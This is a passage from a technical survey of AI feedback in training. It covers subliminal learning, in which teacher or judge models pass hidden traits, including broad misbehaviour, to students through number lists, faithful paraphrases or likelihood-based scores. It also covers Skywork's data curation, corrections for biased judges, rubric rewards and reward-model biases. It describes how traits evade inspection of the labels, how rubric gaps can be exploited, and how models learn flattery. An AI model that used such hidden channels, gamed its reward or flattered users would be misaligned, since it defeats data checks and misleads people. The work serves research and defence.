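A model can pick up another model's traits from training data that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

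Context distillation also transfers the effect of a prompt to a student, but the developer intends that effect. In the owl experiment, the student picked up a preference that nobody could see in the data. Harmful traits can pass the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to misbehave broadly, and a student trained on its number lists misbehaved too, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

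Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then answered unrelated everyday instructions. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters, but remained far less accurate than the teacher.

### Why the starting model matters

In these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the two started from different base models.

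A shared start would matter because a model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a small change that makes "owl" more likely also makes some number lists slightly more likely and others less. For small steps of plain gradient training, this link is symmetrical. If training on "owl" raises the log-probability of a list, training on that list raises the log-probability of "owl" by the same amount. A teacher with a preference for owls writes more of the lists linked to "owl", and a student with the same weights has the same links, so training on those lists makes "owl" more likely in the student too. In a student with different weights, training on the same lists may have no effect on "owl" or may make it less likely.

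In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer even between different base models. Other researchers found clearer transfer across models when the teacher answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences. Follow-up work attributed this clearer transfer to faint traces of the teacher's preference in its answers, which human and model readers could often spot.

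### Traits in faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass from teacher to student through ordinary sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, told to love a particular animal, wrote paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then trained the student on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

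Two of the five preferences passed strongly to the students. These students chose the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often, and the eagle 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points. The owl's gain of 3.6 points was not statistically significant, although the owl preference had passed strongly when students were trained on numbers.

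The effect persisted when the sentences contradicted the trait. A teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. The researchers read the paraphrases that a second model had flagged because they might have softened the insults, and found that about 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases had softened or reversed the insult.

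Nobody systematically checked the paraphrases that weren't flagged, so both models could have missed some differences in meaning. The significance tests measured variation between questions, not between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team generated the data again.

### A student that sees only scores

In RLAIF, the student usually trains on its own answers, and the judge contributes only labels or scores. These offer much less room for a hidden trait to pass to the student than a teacher's text does. But Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that preference labels alone can pass a judge's trait to a student.

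Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied scores. Their students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a favourite animal, which it got from a system prompt or from fine-tuning. Each training step went like this:

1. The student writes eight lists for each of 32 prompts.
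2. The judge scores each list by the logarithm of the probability that the judge itself would have written it. A list that breaks the rules, for example by containing the animal's name, gets the lowest score in its group.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes lists with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

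The training uses a standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), but the score is unusual. Most judges in this field choose between two answers or rate an answer's quality, while this one measures how closely a list resembles its own writing. The result therefore applies most directly to methods that use a model's likelihoods as the reward. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two tests, so the signal doesn't need fine gradations, but the ranks still came from likelihoods.

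Training can shift a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore paired every run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, such as a lemur instead of a sloth. The shift common to both runs in a pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between them.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 combinations. They dropped two because the student wrote too few valid lists, and ran each of the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of twins. They found transfer in 17 combinations at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means about one in twenty such findings would be expected to be false. In all 17, the student moved towards the judge's animal, and six of the 17 used lists containing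 only numbers. One more combination narrowly missed the threshold.

### Small shifts that rarely changed the answers

The shifts were small. The ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between twins by about 7% on average across those 18 combinations, and by about 18% in the strongest one. If both names had started out equally likely, a 7% difference would mean that one twin now gives its judge's animal 50.9% and the other gives that same animal 49.1%.

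These probabilities come from fixed sentences with a gap for the animal's name. For twelve combinations, Kim and Choi also sampled answers and counted which animal the student chose. In two of them, the student chose the judge's animal more often, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests. One of the two was not among the combinations with established transfer.

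One reason is that a model treats "Sloth", "sloth" and "sloths" as different tokens. In one combination, the shift included "Sloth", which often begins a direct answer, and the student's choices changed slightly. In another, the overall shift was about twice as large but did not include "Sloth", and the student's choices stayed the same.

Kim and Choi then tested manners instead of animals, using judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. At the end of training, they established a shift in six of twelve combinations, four towards the judge's manner and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point. Kim and Choi asked each student to describe its own style, so the experiment doesn't show that any student became ruder to users.

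### The four stages of transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a trait can get stuck at any of them:

1. Emission: the trait has to affect the judge's scores.
2. Absorption: the scores have to favour lists that are linked to the trait in the student.
3. Transfer: the small pushes have to add up over the 80 training steps.
4. Behaviour: the shift has to reach the words the student would actually use in an answer.

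Emission appeared in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. When they scored numbers, the animal in the prompt tilted them towards larger or smaller ones. Most of this tilt remained when "You love" was changed to "You hate". The trait still passed in three of the six combinations tested with "You hate", compared with five for "You love". A judge's instructions might therefore tilt its scores towards something they mention only to warn against, though the experiment tested this only with animals.

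Absorption depends on the match between judge and student. For one small step, the change in the student's preference is roughly

η × Σ A(c) × k(c)

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the standardised score of list c, and k(c) is the strength of that list's link to the animal in the student. Suppose four lists have links of 2, −1, 1 and −2. A judge that scores the first and third at +1 and the others at −1 gives a sum of 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, which pushes the student towards the animal. A judge that favours the first and fourth gives 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0. Both judges have clear preferences, but only one of them moves the student.

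A further experiment shows that the scores cause the transfer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained each twin on the average of the two scores, which removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges. The students changed about as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

### Judges from other models

When Kim and Choi swapped the judges, so that a Qwen model scored the Llama student and a Llama model scored the Qwen student, they did not detect transfer in any of the 46 combinations. The judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals in almost all of them, but the judges preferred different lists from those the student's own base model would have preferred with the same favourite animal.

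Failing to detect transfer in one combination is only weak evidence that there is none, because the effect is small and these tests used few runs. The pooled result is stronger evidence, with an average shift of 0.002 on Kim and Choi's scale and a margin of error of about 0.003. The shift was 0.016 when the judge shared the student's base model. Some transfer across families is still possible, but it would be much smaller than when the two share a base model.

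Using a judge from the same family as the student wasn't enough for detectable transfer either. Kim and Choi took eight combinations in which the trait had passed and replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model from each of the two families in turn. None of the 16 tests established transfer. Transfer seems to depend on the judge and student sharing starting weights, and a larger model from the same developer has different ones.

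### The argument that LoRA causes the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the original effect depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W, and trains a small addition to it:

new matrix = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns, so with a rank r of 8, together they have only 64,000 numbers to train. The constant α sets the size of the addition.

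Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists using LoRA at different ranks. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and each was weaker at ranks above and below its peak. Neither preference passed with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The researchers concluded that LoRA at certain ranks leads the student to a solution in which the animal and the numbers are entangled.

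The other evidence concerns the system prompt. The table shows how often, at rank 32, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf. The prompt affects how often the model names wolves even without transfer, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
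| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference was strong only when the test used the same named prompt as the training. Switching the LoRA addition on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching the addition off only at that word removed most of the effect.

Five months later, Feng and colleagues disproved the strong form of the claim. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly when the student trained on 500,000 different lists. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on only 10,000 lists transferred the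 trait with the SGD optimiser but not with AdamW. The judge experiments don't seem to depend on LoRA either, since Kim and Choi describe changes to the student's own weights and mention no adapter.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a fondness for cats is a simple change that explains the whole dataset. A student with many parameters and few examples can memorise the lists instead. Limiting the student or adding examples makes memorising harder, so the student learns the fondness for cats. The KL penalty also limits the student, so it could strengthen the transfer it might be expected to prevent. In one related experiment with DPO, a larger β strengthened the transfer of a hidden preference. The team reported results for the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so these figures show how strong the effect can get, not how strong it usually is.

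The finding about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training and didn't check whether the trait survives a different one. Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but the same data can pass on a trait strongly under one set-up and hardly at all under another.

### Reading the labels and changing the judge

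Reading labels is a good way to catch a judge that misunderstands its instructions, but it can't rule out the judge passing a hidden trait to the student. Each of Kim and Choi's scores is a plausible number attached to a meaningless list, and the trait accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the student. In ordinary preference data, a similar bias would probably matter most when two answers are nearly equal in quality, because a reader would accept either label.

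Kim and Choi propose testing the judge before training by giving it a trait, then the opposite trait, and measuring how its scores for the student's answers change. This only tests for traits the developer has thought of. The forecasts are also rough. A rule based on absorption was right for 57% of combinations when predicting whether transfer would be established, while always predicting "no" would have been right for 61%.

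It also helps to test the judge and the finished student directly. Given the results from Nief and colleagues, those tests should include the system prompt used in training, because a trait might not appear under another one. They should measure probabilities as well as sampled answers, because the probabilities can shift while the answers stay the same.

Using a judge with different starting weights seems to remove most of the hidden channel, at least in small models. It does not block preferences that work through the meaning or style of the answers, so a judge that rewards length or flattery will teach these to a student from any family. Different families also share some errors. Some cues that look meaningless can also pass between families. In the experiments with invented words, judges from both families favoured the letters of their animal's name, and the faint shifts that remained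 in the Qwen student followed this shared cue.

A different base model is even less of a safeguard when the student also learns from another model's text. Olmo 3, for example, learned to give in to users' objections from answers written by Qwen3 models.

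## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the division of labelling between people and models

Public datasets contain tens of millions of preference labels, most of them made by models, but simply training on more of them does little to improve a reward model. When researchers at Skywork AI added 12 million of these labelled pairs to their training data, the reward model did not improve. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, published in July 2025, they instead had people check a small part of the data carefully and had models clean the rest using those checks as a guide.

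### Cleaning 26 million pairs

The team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and set aside up to a million for a first stage with human annotators. This stage ran in eight rounds, which worked roughly like this:

1. Models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is and what the user probably wants, and they write a short guideline for judging that pair.
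2. People check some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. They must look up facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They may consult other models too, but the final choice is theirs.
3. A reward model, trained on labels from judges, tries to predict these verified labels.
4. The program fetches unlabelled pairs that resemble each verified one. It fetches eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
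5. Several judges label the fetched pairs. Their prompts include up to eight similar pairs with verified labels. Each judge votes several times, and the program combines the votes.

Fetching pairs based on the reward model's mistakes focuses the labelling on cases the model handles poorly. The verified examples then show the judges how people decided similar cases.

The second stage covered the remaining pairs without human work. The program compared each existing label with the choice of the best reward model so far, and sent the pair to the judges if the two disagreed. It used another reward model, trained only on verified labels, as a further check. The program kept about 26 million pairs.

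Fewer than 20 human annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That is roughly 100,000 pairs, or one for every 260 in the final dataset. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, checking them would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an earlier run, training on 290,000 cleaned pairs was enough to beat that model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

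The large models that labelled the data averaged 86.0 on the same benchmarks when the team pooled their votes. The small reward model came close to that score and costs much less to run. It also produced better policies than an older Skywork reward model more than three times its size. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with the new reward model and 34.4 with the older one.

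### What the human checks added

The Skywork team also relabelled the verified pairs in four ways and measured how often each method reproduced the verified labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and adaptive retrieval | 93% | 84% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |

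A pair is objective if the right choice is uncontroversial, for example because one answer gets a fact wrong, and subjective if reasonable people might disagree. Adaptive retrieval puts similar verified cases in the judge's prompt.

The table measures agreement with the project's own annotators, who set the reference answers with help from search engines and models, so it doesn't show that models with retrieval are more accurate than people. The retrieved examples came from the same annotators, so a judge could raise its score by picking up their habits, good or bad. The bottom row shows how often people without model tools make the same choice. On objective pairs they differed 19% of the time, presumably often because they couldn't check a fact or a program unaided.

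The training experiments are better evidence because they use outside benchmarks. In the first round, filtering new pairs with judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the judges similar verified cases raised the score by 0.9 points more than leaving those cases out.

Human annotators also needed help to raise the score substantially. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, little more than the judges did. Those who also had the models' descriptions and guidelines raised it by 1.1, and those who could also check answers with search engines and model assistants raised it by 3.2.

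The difference grew over the eight rounds. With human guidance and bad labels reversed, the reward model reached 83.0, compared with 74.5 for the same process without human guidance.

### Choosing the pairs that people check

Skywork's annotators started with pairs the models had labelled objective and uncontroversial. Many of the other pairs were too ambiguous to be worth checking. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both answers were requests for clarification, worded slightly differently. If an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair.

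This seems to contradict the research Lambert cites, in which the best mix sends difficult cases to people. But a pair can be difficult because the judge lacks a fact that a person could look up, or because neither answer is better. A careful check produces useful information only in the first case. To find such cases, Skywork's method uses the reward model's mistakes to identify pairs that models get wrong, and the descriptions to help exclude pairs that nobody could settle.

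The RLTHF experiment also supports targeted checking, because correcting a small share of the pairs by hand improved the labels far more than repeated filtering alone did.

The Skywork team came to think it might work even better to have models describe how the two answers differ and have people check pairs based on that difference. Doing this for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

### Correcting a judge with a small sample

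Targeted checking improves individual labels. If people instead label a random sample, a developer can estimate the judge's systematic error and correct for it across the dataset without rechecking the rest.

Take a judge that favours the longer answer in 70% of a large set of pairs. On a small random sample from the same source, the judge favours the longer answer in 68% of pairs and people do so in 57%. The judge's estimated bias is 11 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is

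70% − (68% − 57%) = 59%

The human figure of 57% comes from a small sample and is subject to chance. The judge favoured longer answers slightly less often in the sample than in the large set, so the sample probably contained a slightly smaller share of pairs in which the longer answer was really better. The correction allows for this.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, which first appeared in February 2026, applies the same subtraction to DPO. The training loss becomes

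loss on all AI labels − (loss on the sample with AI labels − loss on the sample with human labels)

Suppose a policy can learn only how strongly to favour longer answers, and it gives probability P to the longer answer being better. With the AI labels alone, its average loss is −0.70 × ln(P) − 0.30 × ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P is 0.70. After the subtraction, the loss is −0.59 × ln(P) − 0.41 × ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P is 0.59.

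A real policy takes the answers as input, so it can also learn which kinds of pair the judge mislabels, if the sample contains enough of them. Pairs that the judge and the person label the same way cancel out of the correction. If the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers came from different models, the method gives more weight to the human-labelled answers that the other model would have been likely to write.

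The experiments tested the method with deliberately biased judges. In one, a small judge favoured longer summaries and agreed with a set of trusted labels only 63% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy's summary beat the dataset's summary, depending on the share of pairs with trusted labels.

| Share of trusted labels | Simple mixing | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
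| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

A policy trained entirely on trusted labels won 81.6% of the time, so correction recovered only part of the performance lost to the biased judge. But it used trusted labels more efficiently than mixing did, performing about as well with 10% of them as mixing did with 30%. Google's failure to improve summaries by mixing AI and human labels may therefore be due more to the mixing method than to any general problem with combining the two kinds of label.

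No people took part in this experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels and decided which summaries won. When a GPT-6 model judged the results instead, the correction still helped at every share, by between 0.4 and 2.2 points. The method can evidently recover one model's preferences from another model's biased labels. Human labels are noisier, so recovering human preferences may take more labels.

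### When the correction fails

The sample has to represent the large set. Skywork's verified pairs wouldn't qualify, because the team chose them. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of all pairs, when the true figure is 59%, but its error is 25 points on the difficult pairs that people check. Subtracting 25 from 70 gives 45%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 70%. The developer can reweight the sample if it knows how likely each pair was to be chosen, but reweighting can't help with a kind of answer that never appears in the sample.

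The human labels also have to be right on average. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers labels from chatbot users, some of whom click at random when asked to pick between two answers. If half of the human choices in the length example were random clicks, an overall figure of 57% would mean that careful users favoured the longer answer 64% of the time. The judge's bias would then be 4 points, and the right estimate would be 66%. Without accounting for the random clicks, the correction would overstate the judge's bias. Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, since careful users should favour the stronger model more often than careless ones do.

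Even with a good sample, the estimate of the bias can be too noisy to help. If the sample contains 500 pairs, and the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of them, the human labels alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected estimate has the same standard error, so the thousands of AI labels have added almost nothing. The best weighted average of the two estimates has a standard error of 1.9 points, about what 650 human labels would give.

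The correction works much better if the judge's mistakes all go the same way. If the judge disagrees with people on only 11% of pairs, always because it wrongly favours the longer answer, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, which is as precise as using 1,250 human labels. Systematic errors are therefore easier to correct than random ones, once someone has measured them.

The closer a judge's accuracy is to chance, the more human labels are needed to correct its bias. By a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), ensuring that correction reduces the bias takes about ten times as many labels for a judge that is right 60% of the time as for one that is right 90% of the time. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from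 the labelled sample. This introduces a small bias, but it lowered the mean squared error of their estimates by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

Correcting a judge's bias without any trusted labels is guesswork. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate quality from a preference for length. If a judge scores long answers one point higher than short ones, the long answers may be a full point better, or they may be half a point better and get a half-point bonus for length. The judge makes the same choices either way. In data from real judges, using 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two.

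Methods that claim to remove length bias using only comparisons therefore assume that length and quality are unrelated. Where longer answers tend to be better, these methods remove some of the preference for quality along with the bias. In tests by Xu and colleagues, correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. A few trusted labels can show whether a correction helps on a given task. Another solution is to have the judge compare short and long versions of the same content, because any preference between them must come from length.

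A correction for one judge may not suit another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. A length penalty meant to correct one of those three would make Claude's bias worse.

### At most half the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are right. The developer has a few true labels and any number of verdicts from a judge. They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, no unbiased method of correcting the verdicts using a random sample can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

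The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited AI labels, each true label is worth as much as

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed a half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the value of a label can at most double.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge assesses 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, because its errors are as common as the model's. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs about 560 true labels instead of 1,000. A judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information and save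 no labels.

In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chat benchmark, the possible saving was below half, and often far below, in every case but one. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the saving somewhat.

The limit doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of true labels needed by up to a factor of four. The limit also applies to people, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

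The proof concerns evaluation, where the aim is to measure one average precisely. A reward model learns general patterns from many pairs, and a policy can improve even with imprecise labels. The limit therefore doesn't rule out Skywork's ratio of one verified pair to 260. The limit matters more when a developer wants to test whether a new policy is better than the last one. If the policy has become as good as the judge, most of the evidence still has to come from people or another source of true labels.

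### People write the criteria and models apply them

People can write down what a good answer should contain and let a model check for it, instead of labelling examples. Constitutional AI did this with general principles that applied to every question, whereas a rubric lists criteria for one question.

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in May 2025. Physicians wrote its rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers a single expectation, such as getting a fact right or referring the user to urgent care when necessary. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a person or a model marks whether the answer meets it.

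A rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 4 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that advises emergency care and does nothing else on the list gets 5 of the 8 available points, or 0.625. This score can be used directly as a reward in training.

A rubric can score any answer to the question, so unlike a preference label, it doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. The judge's task is also narrower. Deciding whether an answer recommends emergency care takes less medical knowledge than deciding which of two answers is better, so a model should more easily agree with a physician. They could still easily disagree on a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly".

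Researchers have since used rubrics as training rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites HealthBench, work on such rewards, and several attempts to have models write the rubrics.

A comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some idea of how well criteria work. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, splits a prompt into requirements and tests an answer against each one. On one demanding benchmark it scored 82.1, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which uses no criteria. LMUnit was better at spotting factual errors (87.2 against 84.6) but worse at telling whether an answer had followed precise instructions (54.4 against 66.2), which is surprising because such instructions seem easy to turn into criteria. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't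 show how much the criteria contributed.

A policy trained with a rubric as its reward can also exploit the rubric's gaps, because the score ignores any strength or fault that no criterion covers. In the chest-pain example, an answer could earn all 8 points and still include an invented drug interaction.

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time, and models can do some of this work. Skywork's models wrote a guideline for each pair, and people who checked a sample of 500 pairs rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. In Skywork's process, people applied criteria that models had written, which is the reverse of HealthBench. A bad criterion affects the score of every answer to its question, so an expert who corrects one fixes many labels.

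## Flaws that AI labels take from people and flaws they add

Developers can correct a judge's bias only if they know to look for it. Some biases also occur in human labels, so replacing human raters with a model may change little. The model introduces others, such as a preference for its own writing. AI labels also contain far less disagreement than human labels, and some of the lost disagreement was worth keeping.

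### Length, confidence and flattery

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked five reward models for known faults. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

For the length test, the team gave each school mathematics problem a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. Padding shouldn't affect how often a model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. The older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models did the opposite and preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier bias toward long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

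All five models penalized hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one that sounded certain. A policy trained on these rewards would learn not to express uncertainty.

To test for flattery, the team took only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. An unbiased model would still choose the right answer every time, whatever the user suggested.

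| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The DeBERTa model has the worst figure in the first column, but flattery is probably not the main reason. When the user suggested the right answer, the model chose it only 60% of the time, so any suggestion seems to have confused it. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case of flattery, since it nearly always followed a user who was right and usually followed one who was wrong.

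Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. Before the model computed its score, they replaced each activation h with

h − (p · h) p

which deletes the part of h that lies along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This reduced the biases on length and hedging, and average accuracy on a general test stayed between 69% and 70%. It didn't work for flattery. Making a model agree less with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right, presumably because agreeing with a user is often the correct thing to do.

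Prompted judges share these weaknesses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already compared. To test whether judges favor confident answers, for example, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain, keeping the content of both. The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after such a change. The last column covers every bias that applied to the judge, up to twelve.

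| Judge | Length | Confidence | Flattery | Order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 13.7 | – | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
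| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

Prometheus did worst overall even though its developers had trained it specifically as a judge.

These figures count every correct verdict that changed, including changes that had nothing to do with bias. Across all the tests, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Much of Claude's 10.2% therefore looks like random error, while GPT-3.5's mistakes were mostly systematic.

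The test may also miss some biases that leading models share. For most of the biases, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the answer that people had preferred. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed the meaning, but it would also remove pairs in which the bias had led Gemini to choose the other answer. All the judges in the table are much older than today's leading models.

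### Whether judges learned these biases from people

Human raters also like length and flattery. Google's raters tended to favour longer summaries, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. It is less certain that people share the bias towards confidence, because Fein and colleagues measured how reward models respond to hedging, not how people do.

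A judge can share a bias with people without having learned it from their labels. Agreeable replies may be common in the text a model reads during pretraining, or the bias may come from another model's labels or answers. A proper test would start with a single base model and measure its bias before any preference training. The researchers would then train several copies on the same pairs, with a different set of labels for each:

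- the original human labels
- human labels rebalanced so that, between equally good answers, the flattering one wins half the time
- labels from a judge.

If flattery rose in the first copy but not in the second, the human labels caused it. The third copy would show whether the bias can also arise without human labels. The hard part is deciding which answers are equally good, because the raters who decide may like flattery too.

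Fein and colleagues didn't examine how much of each bias models learn during RLHF, and nobody seems to have published the full experiment. A few comparisons in existing results offer partial evidence.

JudgeBiasBench includes two Skywork reward models that were built on the same Llama model but trained on different preference data. A confident tone turned 21.6% of the older model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but only 6.3% of the newer model's, so that bias depends heavily on the preference data. Flattery had almost the same effect on both (13.6% and 13.7%). The bias toward flattery might come from Llama itself, or both datasets might reward flattery equally. Skywork's newer data mixes human and AI labels, so the confidence result doesn't show which kind of label was responsible.

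Earlier chat training doesn't seem to matter much. Flattery reversed 18.8% of the correct verdicts from an Allen Institute reward model built on an untuned Llama model, and 19.8% and 20.5% for two built on chat versions. The base model matters more. Fein and colleagues tested two Skywork models of the same size, trained in the same way, and the one built on Qwen chose the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, compared with 31% for the one built on Llama.

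The bias can also spread without human comparisons. Olmo 3 gave in to users much more often after training on pairs that its developers had labelled by model size, though the Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers may have learned the habit from people.

### Order effects and self-preference

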